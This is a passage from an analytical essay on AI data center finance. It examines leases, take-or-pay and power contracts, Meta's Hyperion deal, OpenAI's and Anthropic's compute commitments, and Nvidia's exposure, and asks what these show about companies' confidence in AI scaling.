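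| Signed lease not yet begun | Microsoft's $329.1 billion of future leases | Undisclosed, and some leases depend on conditions |
| Take-or-pay contract | Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon | Up to all the remaining payments |
| Long-term power contract | Microsoft's 20-year deal for power from Three Mile Island | Undisclosed |
| Installed equipment | xAI's Colossus 1 | The price paid, minus what others will pay to buy or rent it |

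Companies can announce far more than they have contracted for. Bisnow reports that Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana will start with two gigawatts of AI computing, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said it could eventually surpass five. Meta is not committed to building the extra three gigawatts, and the $500 billion figure for Stargate was not binding when OpenAI announced it. A letter of intent records a deal that two parties hope to sign. It usually lets either withdraw, though it can include binding terms on matters such as confidentiality.

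Companies change their spending forecasts for reasons that have little to do with their belief in scaling. In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* attributes the cut to partners who delivered data center capacity late. Amazon kept its forecast of $220 billion, although it had already spent about $172 billion in nine months. That left $48 billion for the fourth quarter, 37% less than it spent in the third. According to 董's *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, investors suspected that the forecast was out of date.

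Microsoft had also agreed to rent about 240 megawatts in Ward County, Texas, from Nscale, a neocloud that said Microsoft could take more. Microsoft declined the extra capacity, mainly because the site was still waiting for approval of its power connection, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nayar's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. A company can drop an option like this without changing its mind about AI.

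A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon appears to work this way. But the value of such a promise depends on the customer's finances, since a bankrupt lab would pay little of what it owed.

Power contracts can last even longer. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Companies seldom publish the exit terms of such contracts. A buyer that can resell the electricity loses only the difference between the contract price and the market price.

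The ranking is therefore approximate. xAI could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic after building it, whereas a tenant with 15 years left on a lease may find nobody to take over the lease.

### Leases that have not begun

A data center lease usually begins when the landlord hands over the finished building. Until then, the tenant normally pays no rent, and US accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet, so the total appears only in a footnote. In June 2025, Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers (Microsoft, 2025). The total rose to $155.1 billion in December, $196.6 billion in March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026, quarterly filing), and $329.1 billion in June (Microsoft, 2026, annual filing).

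Wachter and Wachter used the growth up to March as evidence for their estimate of 2027 capex. The June total would support a higher estimate if all the leases were equally firm, but Microsoft says some depend on contractual conditions. Its March filing had no such qualification, so part of the $132.5 billion increase may be easier to abandon than the earlier leases. The increase also differs from the value of newly signed contracts because, as BTW Media's *Microsoft $329.1bn uncommenced datacentre leases* (2026) points out, some leases begin and leave the total while Microsoft adds, revises or loses others.

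The headline figure is large partly because it adds up many years of payments without discounting them. On finance leases already under way in June 2026, Microsoft had $89.7 billion left to pay but recorded a debt of $66.6 billion, because the rest was interest. Microsoft's future leases will start between fiscal 2027 and 2033 and last one to 20 years. If they lasted 15 years on average, the $329.1 billion due on them would come to about $22 billion a year, compared with the $170 billion of capex Microsoft expects for 2026.

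Other hyperscalers are making similar commitments. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) counts about $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet started at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Meta's total grew by 27.5% in one quarter and Alphabet's by 53.2%. *Microsoft and Meta Commit to $50bn in New Data Center Leases* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Bloomberg counted just over $700 billion in March 2026 for a group that also included CoreWeave. The companies evidently expect to need far more data center space in the 2030s.

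### What buildings and chips are worth later

The loss from a failed project also depends on what the company bought. A building with a grid connection can serve ordinary cloud customers or another tenant, while chips lose value within years as better ones arrive. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the June quarter of 2026 went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to BTW Media.

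Suppose two projects cost the same and would each gain 100 if scaling continued. If scaling stopped, the owner of a project made up mostly of chips would lose 60. The owner of one made up mostly of land, buildings and power equipment would lose only 20, because they could resell much of it. To expect a profit, the first owner would have to put the chance that scaling continues above 37.5%, and the second above about 17%.

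Evidence on the value of old chips is thin and conflicting. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had declined to renew a rental contract with Oracle because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its specifications, according to *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), a post on the partisan blog Freedom Bunker. Oracle replied that demand for older chips remained strong and that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Both accounts could be true during a shortage, when some customers insist on new chips and others accept whatever is available. Neither shows what used chips would sell for if demand fell and many owners wanted to sell at once. A company that counts on resale to limit its loss may then find few buyers.

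Accounting estimates don't settle the matter either. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft has raised the expected life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. ServerNews cites a 2024 Uptime Institute study that put the average life of a data center at 11.3 years. Microsoft's longer estimate also removed some future leases from its reported capex, which includes finance leases. A lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of a building's life, and a 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one.

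### How Meta financed Hyperion

A company can also arrange for others to bear part of the loss. Meta did so in October 2025, when it financed Hyperion through a private capital deal that OODA Loop's *Blue Owl Seals Largest Private Capital Deal for Meta’s AI Growth* describes as the largest on record.

Meta owns 20% of the project, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025). Blue Owl specializes in private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Meta will operate the campus and rent it from the joint venture.

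The borrower was Beignet Investor, a company that exists only to finance a particular project. Its debts do not automatically become Meta's. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) puts the bond issue at $27.3 billion. Pimco was among the buyers, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Investors also supplied about $2.5 billion in equity, so more than 90% of the money raised was debt.

Meta took on much of the construction risk. Its leases start in June 2029, according to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on a report by the credit-rating agency S&P. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay full rent, though it gradually receives credits in return. It must also cover any costs above 105% of the budget.

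Meta's initial leases last four years, so it can first leave in 2033. It can extend them four years at a time, up to 20 years in total. Bisnow notes that hyperscalers' leases typically run for at least ten years, so investors wanted protection against an early exit. Meta gave the joint venture a residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain conditions hold, it must make a capped cash payment based on what the campus is worth at the time.

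Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta has guaranteed a value of $20 billion. If Meta left when the campus was worth $12 billion, it would owe the $8 billion difference, provided that was below the cap. It would owe nothing if the campus was worth $25 billion. The guarantee appears to cover every date on which Meta could decline to renew (2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045). The guarantee would cost Meta most if AI fell short of expectations, because few other tenants would then want the campus.

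The short leases also have an accounting benefit. To keep the campus off its balance sheet, Meta has to maintain that renewal is "not reasonably certain", according to *Hyperion SPV*, an unsigned set of notes. IFR's columnist thinks this is hard to reconcile with the risk that bond investors believe they have taken. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning that it required especially difficult judgment.

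Meta's possible loss on Hyperion is therefore somewhere between the cost of a four-year rental and the full $27 billion, depending largely on the cap and the campus's later value. The leases seem to cover only the buildings, in which case Meta also has to buy the chips and bear the risk that they become obsolete.

### What it costs to shift a loss

Hyperscalers have other ways to pass on losses. Amazon has arranged an $8 billion special-purpose vehicle to buy Nvidia chips, according to 董. Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to renting capacity from neoclouds, Freedom Bunker relays. If a customer leaves when its contract ends, the neocloud and its lenders are left with aging chips. Microsoft accounts for about 42% of the neocloud Nscale's $103 billion in contracts.

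In the base example, if others bear 60% of the downside, the decider's loss falls from 60 to 24, and the belief threshold falls from 37.5% to 24/124, or about 19%. The project is just as risky, but the decider needs only about half as much confidence to go ahead.

That calculation assumes the others take the risk for free. If they charge a fee, f, whether or not the project succeeds, the decider gains 100 − f or loses 24 + f:

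belief threshold = (24 + f) / 124

The others lose 36 if the project fails. If they think it has a 37.5% chance of success, they need a fee of 36 × 0.625, or 22.5, to break even, and that fee raises the decider's threshold back to 37.5%. If they put the chance at 80%, they need only 7.2, and the threshold is about 25%. Shifting losses therefore lowers the threshold for a doubtful company mainly when the others are more optimistic than it is or charge too little for the risk.

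### Whether lenders judge AI or the tenant

This could make lenders' decisions a useful, separate source of evidence. A lender who would lose money if a data center stood empty has good reason to study the demand for AI. But a lender with a strong guarantee from the tenant only needs to know whether the tenant can pay. Meta could probably pay Hyperion's investors from its advertising business even if its AI research failed.

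Such a guarantee also leaves most of the loss with the tenant. If Hyperion's guarantee covers nearly everything investors could lose, Meta's threshold stays close to 37.5%, and the bond sale is weak evidence of what bondholders think of AI. The less the guarantee covers, the lower Meta's threshold and the stronger that evidence.

Hyperion's bondholders seem to rely mainly on Meta, given its guarantee and its promise to pay rent during delays. Blue Owl's funds had more reason to examine the project itself, since owners normally take losses before lenders do. The consultancy Arthur D. Little did commercial due diligence on the deal, but Fortune reports that the firm was advising Meta.

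Lenders to neoclouds also rely on the tenant's credit. Nayar describes contracts with blue-chip technology companies as critical to neoclouds' fundraising, and notes that customers such as Anthropic often lack Microsoft's proven credit. If ten lenders finance ten sites because Microsoft has signed a contract for each, their loans may reflect only Microsoft's judgment about AI. Lenders also receive the same interest whether AI transforms the economy or earns just enough to cover the rent, so even a loan based on the lender's own view of AI implies only modest optimism.

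### Less cash and more outside money in 2026

For most of the boom, the largest hyperscalers could pay for their data centers from their own cash. But in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. The table gives figures in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
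|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 |

Most of these numbers come from the Financial Times, as relayed by Finance.ua, but Alphabet's capex comes from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The three companies with negative figures spent a combined $44.7 billion more than they took in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. The quarter was Meta's first negative one since it went public in 2012. The Business Times reports that Alphabet had its first in the second quarter of 2026, when it fell short by $5.9 billion. Even so, Alphabet and Amazon said in October that their capex would rise considerably in 2027, though neither gave a figure.

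A company can have negative free cash flow without unusual faith in AI. Amazon's was negative $23.5 billion over the twelve months to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). It was negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026.

Amazon has borrowed heavily to keep building. 董 reports that it took on $115.1 billion of new long-term debt in the first nine months of 2026, about two-thirds of its net capex. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion, while its cash fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion. This is ordinary company debt, which does not shift losses as Hyperion's bonds might. Amazon owes the money whatever happens to its data centers, so its shareholders bear the loss unless Amazon loses so much that it cannot repay.

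New shares would spread both the loss and the gain. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from chip makers. Finance.ua does not specify the type of security, but Business Standard describes both plans as equity. Oracle has already sold $10 billion of stock at $116 a share, Freedom Bunker reports.

In the base example, suppose new shareholders buy 60% of the project at a fair price. The existing owners' loss falls to 24 and their gain to 40, so their threshold is still 37.5% (24/64). Owners who were certain of enormous profits would prefer to borrow and keep those profits. Large share sales would therefore be mild evidence against extreme confidence, although a confident company might also sell shares because it had already borrowed as much as it safely could.

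## Stargate and the AI labs' compute commitments

A hyperscaler like Microsoft could absorb the loss on a bad data center. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy compute worth many times their annual revenue, and they can keep those promises only if their revenue grows very fast or investors keep funding them. Hyperscalers build data centers partly because of these promises, so an outsider needs to know how firm the promises are and what they show about the labs.

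### The $500 billion announcement

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners, including the Japanese investment group SoftBank, presented Stargate at the White House. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were the other initial shareholders.

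According to Fortune (2025), SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called Stargate's $500 billion a goal and told the same audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The partners did not say how much each would contribute. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI intended to put in about $19 billion each, together less than 8% of the total. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) adds that part of the first $100 billion would be debt that SoftBank would have to raise from outside lenders.

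Some of the construction had also begun before the announcement. DatacenterDynamics reported that the first site was probably an existing project in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. An outsider who had already counted Abilene as evidence of Oracle's optimism should not have counted it again when it became part of Stargate.

### From $500 billion to $1.4 trillion

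OpenAI's commitments grew sharply in autumn 2025. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, about three times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The other rows in the table come from the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Partner | Size | Status when announced |
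|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate's shareholders | $500 billion over four years | Plan |
| September 2025 | Oracle | $300 billion over about five years, as reported | Contract, exit terms unpublished |
| September 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, in stages | Signed agreement, price unpublished |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Term sheet (an outline of a deal) |
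| October 2025 | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Purchase contract |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Purchase contract |

On November 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and OpenAI later said that it had. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue. Spread evenly over eight years, they came to $175 billion a year, almost nine times revenue.

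But OpenAI was not obliged to pay the whole $1.4 trillion. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon add up to $588 billion, or 42% of it. For most of the rest, the companies gave the capacity in gigawatts but not the price, and some of those deals were not yet contracts. Even for the $588 billion in contracts, outsiders don't know what OpenAI would owe if it ended them early. The $1.4 trillion also overlaps with Stargate's $500 billion, because Oracle is building Stargate sites.

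OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then. Reports in autumn 2026, some based on unnamed sources, put it at between $50 billion and $70 billion a year. At the lower figure, $1.4 trillion would be 28 times annual revenue, though OpenAI has since signed more deals.

### A different total for spending through 2030

During 2026, press reports put OpenAI's expected compute spending through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, and then $856 billion. These forecasts measure something different from the $1.4 trillion total of commitments, so the $600 billion figure doesn't show that OpenAI drastically cut its plans. The forecasts cover all expected spending through 2030, including on compute OpenAI has not yet ordered, while the $1.4 trillion covers only existing commitments, including those due after 2030.

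The difference in time span alone could explain most of the gap. If the $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion a year, nearly the same as the $175 billion implied by Altman's total. The three forecasts are more useful when compared with one another. If they all use the same definition, OpenAI's expected spending rose by 43% within the year.

### What exists on the ground

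By November 2026, Stargate had one nearly finished campus and several more under construction. Oracle called the Abilene campus "nearly complete" and said OpenAI's Astra model was trained there (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). At the next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

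Construction in Shackelford County was well under way in October, before the campus had permission for all the power it needed. The first permit for its gas plant allowed 709 megawatts, less than half the requirement, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. A permit for 2,582 megawatts followed in November. The builder, Vantage Data Centers, was therefore willing to spend money on a site that might have been short of electricity. This is stronger evidence of confidence than any announcement, but the confidence was Vantage's and not necessarily OpenAI's.

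OpenAI doesn't own the chips at every site either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists a third campus, still under construction in September 2026, where the chips belong to Oracle. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the campus will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Announcements of new data centers have continued to outpace completions. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). A month later, it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). SoftBank is now both an investor in OpenAI and its landlord. The campus alone would have slightly more capacity than Dylan Patel expected Microsoft to have in total in 2028.

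The Oracle contract was still in force in late November. Oracle said that, after a final sale of $20 billion in debt and shares, it had raised all the money it needed to fulfill the contract. It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, though Dina notes that it did not say which reports it meant. If Oracle is right, it can afford to build the data centers, but its forecast of positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year presumably depends on whether OpenAI can afford to rent them.

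### Why a promise can be too big to reveal much

If OpenAI can't pay Oracle and its other partners, its shareholders can lose their shares but aren't personally responsible for the debt. This limited liability makes very large commitments harder to interpret as evidence of insiders' belief in scaling.

A lab might agree to pay 300 for compute that will earn 500 if scaling continues but only 60 if it stops. The lab would then either gain 200 or fall 240 short. If its owners had to cover the whole shortfall, they would need to believe that scaling had at least a 240/440 chance of continuing, or about 55%, for the deal to be worthwhile. But if the rest of the lab would be worth only 50 after scaling stopped, the owners could lose only that 50, and their partners would lose the other 190. The owners would then need to believe the chance was at least 50/250, or 20%.

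An owner who saw a 30% chance of success would sign. He would expect to gain 25, while his partners, if they only broke even when things went well, would expect to lose 133. Finance researchers call this risk shifting. Because of it, a smaller contract would be stronger evidence of the owner's confidence. If the same lab had signed a contract a fifth as large, it would have stood to gain 40 or lose 48, and it could have paid the 48 in full. The owner would then have signed only if he saw a chance of success above 48/88, which is again 55%.

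Large commitments can also help a lab raise the money to honor them, because a lab that has secured scarce capacity looks like a future winner. Anthropic has told investors that future demand for advanced AI is likely to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. If investors reward labs for signing contracts, even a lab with doubts about scaling has a reason to sign them.

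Defenders of the inference from spending to belief can reply, correctly, that bankruptcy would be a disaster for the people who run the lab, because founders and employees hold much of their wealth in its shares. But if scaling stopped, the shares of a lab valued for its future models would fall sharply even if it owed Oracle nothing, so the contract puts at risk only the value that would have remained. In the example, if the rest of the lab would still be worth 240 or more, the owners bear the whole loss and the threshold goes back up to 55%. The reply is therefore strongest for a lab that could run a valuable business on today's models.

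A second reply is that the partners understand the risk. Oracle has borrowed and sold new shares to build for OpenAI, so its shareholders will lose money if OpenAI doesn't pay. Oracle must have thought OpenAI would probably pay, or someone else would rent the space. But like a neocloud's lenders, Oracle was judging a tenant, and it may have relied largely on what OpenAI told it. Partners who worry about losses can also demand better terms, but OpenAI's contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check whether its partners did.

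### What Anthropic has signed

Much more is known about Anthropic's commitments than OpenAI's, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their obligations. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and Altman has said it won't go public this year, Tom's Hardware reports. The table shows the terms in Anthropic's September draft, as reported by CNA.

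| Partner | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion to April 2036 | Similar |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion to May 2033 | No exit unless Microsoft breaks the contract and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | No exit for either side except in a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
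| AMD | More than $20 billion | Undisclosed |

These amounts add up to the $518 billion that Anthropic gave as its minimum spending over a decade. Anthropic said about 80% of it was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, and the first four rows make up that share. The xAI deal is far weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice. If the rent is $15 billion a year, as Epoch AI reported, those 90 days would cost Anthropic less than $4 billion.

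Anthropic's published totals then rose quickly. The October prospectus left the total blank, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The amended version of November 2 gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later it was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

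The 74% rise in Anthropic's commitments over six weeks overstates the growth in its plans, because the later totals run to 2045, whereas the draft covered a decade. The later totals also include new deals, such as a $63 billion chip financing announced on October 26. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* mentions a further $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Some of the increase reflects larger orders from the same suppliers. For example, the commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the draft to $121.3 billion in early November.

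### Whether Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Its commitments are therefore about 13 times its annualized revenue, compared with 70 times for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The gap is even wider per year, because Anthropic's payments are spread over 19 years and Altman's total covered eight. But Anthropic's figure consists of signed purchase commitments and leases, while Altman's included deals that existed only in outline.

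The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Observer reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. That leaves an average of roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030 if its revenue stopped growing immediately. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and expected $84.6 billion from its share sales. The total is about $519 billion, against about $450 billion of commitments. That leaves $69 billion, or $16 billion a year, which is about the annual rate at which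 Anthropic was spending on everything except compute in the first half of 2026.

On these figures, Anthropic could barely survive until 2031 with no growth, and by then it would have used up its cash and credit and still owe another $450 billion. It would fail sooner if its revenue fell. So for the next few years, Anthropic's owners have a lot of their own money at risk, and the limited-liability argument applies less to them than it did to OpenAI's owners in late 2025. This fits Amodei's stated fear of ordering more compute than revenue could support. The payments due after 2030 are weaker evidence of the owners' beliefs, because others would probably bear much of that cost if the owners turned out to be wrong.

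Anthropic's revenue could fall. About 80% of its sales in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. Anthropic warned that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline. It also warned that it might need to raise more money sooner than planned, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic's insiders doubt its prospects, although the contract terms do make its revenue less secure.

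### How Anthropic's partners protect themselves

Anthropic's deals with Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, show who would lose money if a lab failed. In the $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment is sold. If it sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference between the sale price and that 72.5%. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

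The chips might well sell cheaply. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA points out that they are harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom has taken a large risk on Anthropic by guaranteeing most of the debt, although it also earns money from the chips.

Broadcom charges for some of this risk. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by giving Broadcom convertible notes that pay 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount to the market price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These terms move part of the loss back to Anthropic's owners, which raises their belief threshold. They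 also suggest that partners who have seen Anthropic's accounts consider disappointing revenue a real possibility.

### Paying extra for compute now

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. This was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic had already spent this money, and it was its own, so it must have thought extra compute was very valuable at the time, though it need not have expected the same in 2030. The price difference also gives labs an ordinary reason to sign long contracts, since a buyer that is sure it will need the compute for two years may accept a seven-year deal to get the lower price.

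In November, Anthropic added a more direct statement about progress to its prospectus. Rijo quotes the company as saying that its internal estimates for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This is more credible than a remark in an interview because it is in a company filing, but Anthropic says only that it "may" meet the definition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the whole business plan as a bet on AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

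## The interests of chip vendors and cloud providers

Much of the money that hyperscalers and labs spend on compute goes to Nvidia, whose executives are among the most quoted believers in scaling. Data centers brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Nvidia is among the companies that know the most about orders for AI chips and gain the most when customers think they need them.

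### Three scaling laws and the company that sells the chips

On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2024, Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the company and its chief executive until November 2026, responded to the reports of a plateau. He said that pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, still improved with scale but was no longer enough by itself. He said labs could also scale post-training, which refines the model afterwards, and test-time compute, which the model uses while answering. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he said demand was so strong because there were more developers of large models than a year earlier, the compute going into pre-training and post-training was still growing exponentially, and OpenAI's o1 had introduced "a new scaling law called test time scaling".

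Nvidia made the three scaling laws a regular part of its marketing. Briski explained them on the company's blog in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, and Nvidia wrote in another post that together they "explain the demand for GPUs", the type of chip it sells. A later post added AI agents, which scale "actions".

Huang's answer and the plateau reports could both be true, because a lab can spend exponentially more on training and still get disappointing results from each run. He was right that test-time compute would matter, but outsiders learned that from the results of reasoning models. Nvidia would have welcomed a new reason for customers to buy chips whether or not it was valid. Suppose Nvidia would promote a new scaling law 95% of the time if the law were real and 90% of the time if it were not. An outsider who thought the law was 50% likely to be real should then raise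 that estimate only to 51% after hearing Nvidia promote it.

Huang's answers in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) show that the company's optimism depends little on any one view of AI. He said that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly, and that both open and closed models were good for Nvidia. He also said that self-improving AI would raise demand further, although he called milestones such as AGI "kind of senseless". On the same call, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, lowered the forecast for profit margins because memory chips had become much more expensive. Her statement is more credible than the rest because it was unwelcome news for investors, and it supports Nvidia's claim that AI hardware is scarce.

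### Customers' orders are customers' bets

Nvidia announced on the August call that Amazon would install another two million of its GPUs by mid-2028. If those chips sit idle, Amazon bears most of the loss, because Nvidia earns its profit when it sells them. Nvidia would lose later orders, but it would not have to refund the earlier ones. Its revenue is therefore evidence of what its customers believe. Most of that evidence is already in the hyperscalers' capex, so citing both record capex and record chip sales largely counts the same money twice.

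Nvidia takes risks of its own, and they have grown quickly. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the August call, and Tunguz.

| What Nvidia has at risk | Amount | How it could lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity | $390 billion (October 2026) | It can't use or resell the parts |
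| Guarantees for other companies' obligations | Up to $118 billion (October) | Tenants default |
| Revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds | $32 billion (October) | Nobody else rents the capacity |
| Investments in frontier labs | Nearly $50 billion (August) | The shares fall |
| Inventory | $32 billion (July) | The stock goes unsold |
| Customers' unpaid bills | $63 billion (July) | Customers don't pay |

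Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, the sum of the first three rows. That total includes both purchases Nvidia has agreed to make and payments it may never owe. Kress has also said Nvidia could prepay suppliers to help them expand, which would put more of its cash at risk.

Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45. Tunguz interprets this as Nvidia financing its less wealthy buyers, but Kress attributed it to longer payment terms for large orders from customers with strong credit. If she is right, the unpaid bills carry little risk.

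Nvidia's supply commitments are the best evidence that it believes its own forecasts. It expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Based on its results and forecast for the current year, that growth would bring revenue to about $740 billion. At its expected gross margin of 72–73%, the cost of those sales would be about $200 billion, and Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of supplies for that year.

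But Nvidia doesn't need much confidence to make such a commitment. Parts for $100 of chips cost it about $27.50, so it gains $72.50 if it sells the chips and loses at most $27.50 if it doesn't. It can therefore expect to profit if it thinks the chance of selling them is above 27.5%. If revenue stayed flat at about $424 billion, Nvidia might be left with $87 billion of unneeded parts, but it would still have made more than $300 billion in gross profit on the chips it sold.

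### How the OpenAI investment goes around in a circle

Nvidia's investments in its customers are harder to interpret. In circular financing, a vendor gives a customer money that the customer spends on the vendor's products. The best-known example began with the September 2025 letter of intent, in which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Lichtenberg, 2025). *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI* (Mishra, 2026) describes the letter as non-binding and the money as tied to that deployment. Nvidia still listed the partnership among its data center highlights in November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025).

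The plan collapsed within months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) relayed a report that talks had stalled after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns. Huang then told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). In February, Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead. Nvidia said in August that it had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, which is consistent with a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, but it did not say how much had gone to OpenAI.

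Longport's *Rumors come true?* reports that OpenAI planned to spend most of the money from that funding round on Nvidia hardware. If it spent all $30 billion of Nvidia's investment that way, the money would move in three steps:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion and receives shares.
2. OpenAI spends the $30 billion on Nvidia chips, either directly or through a cloud company.
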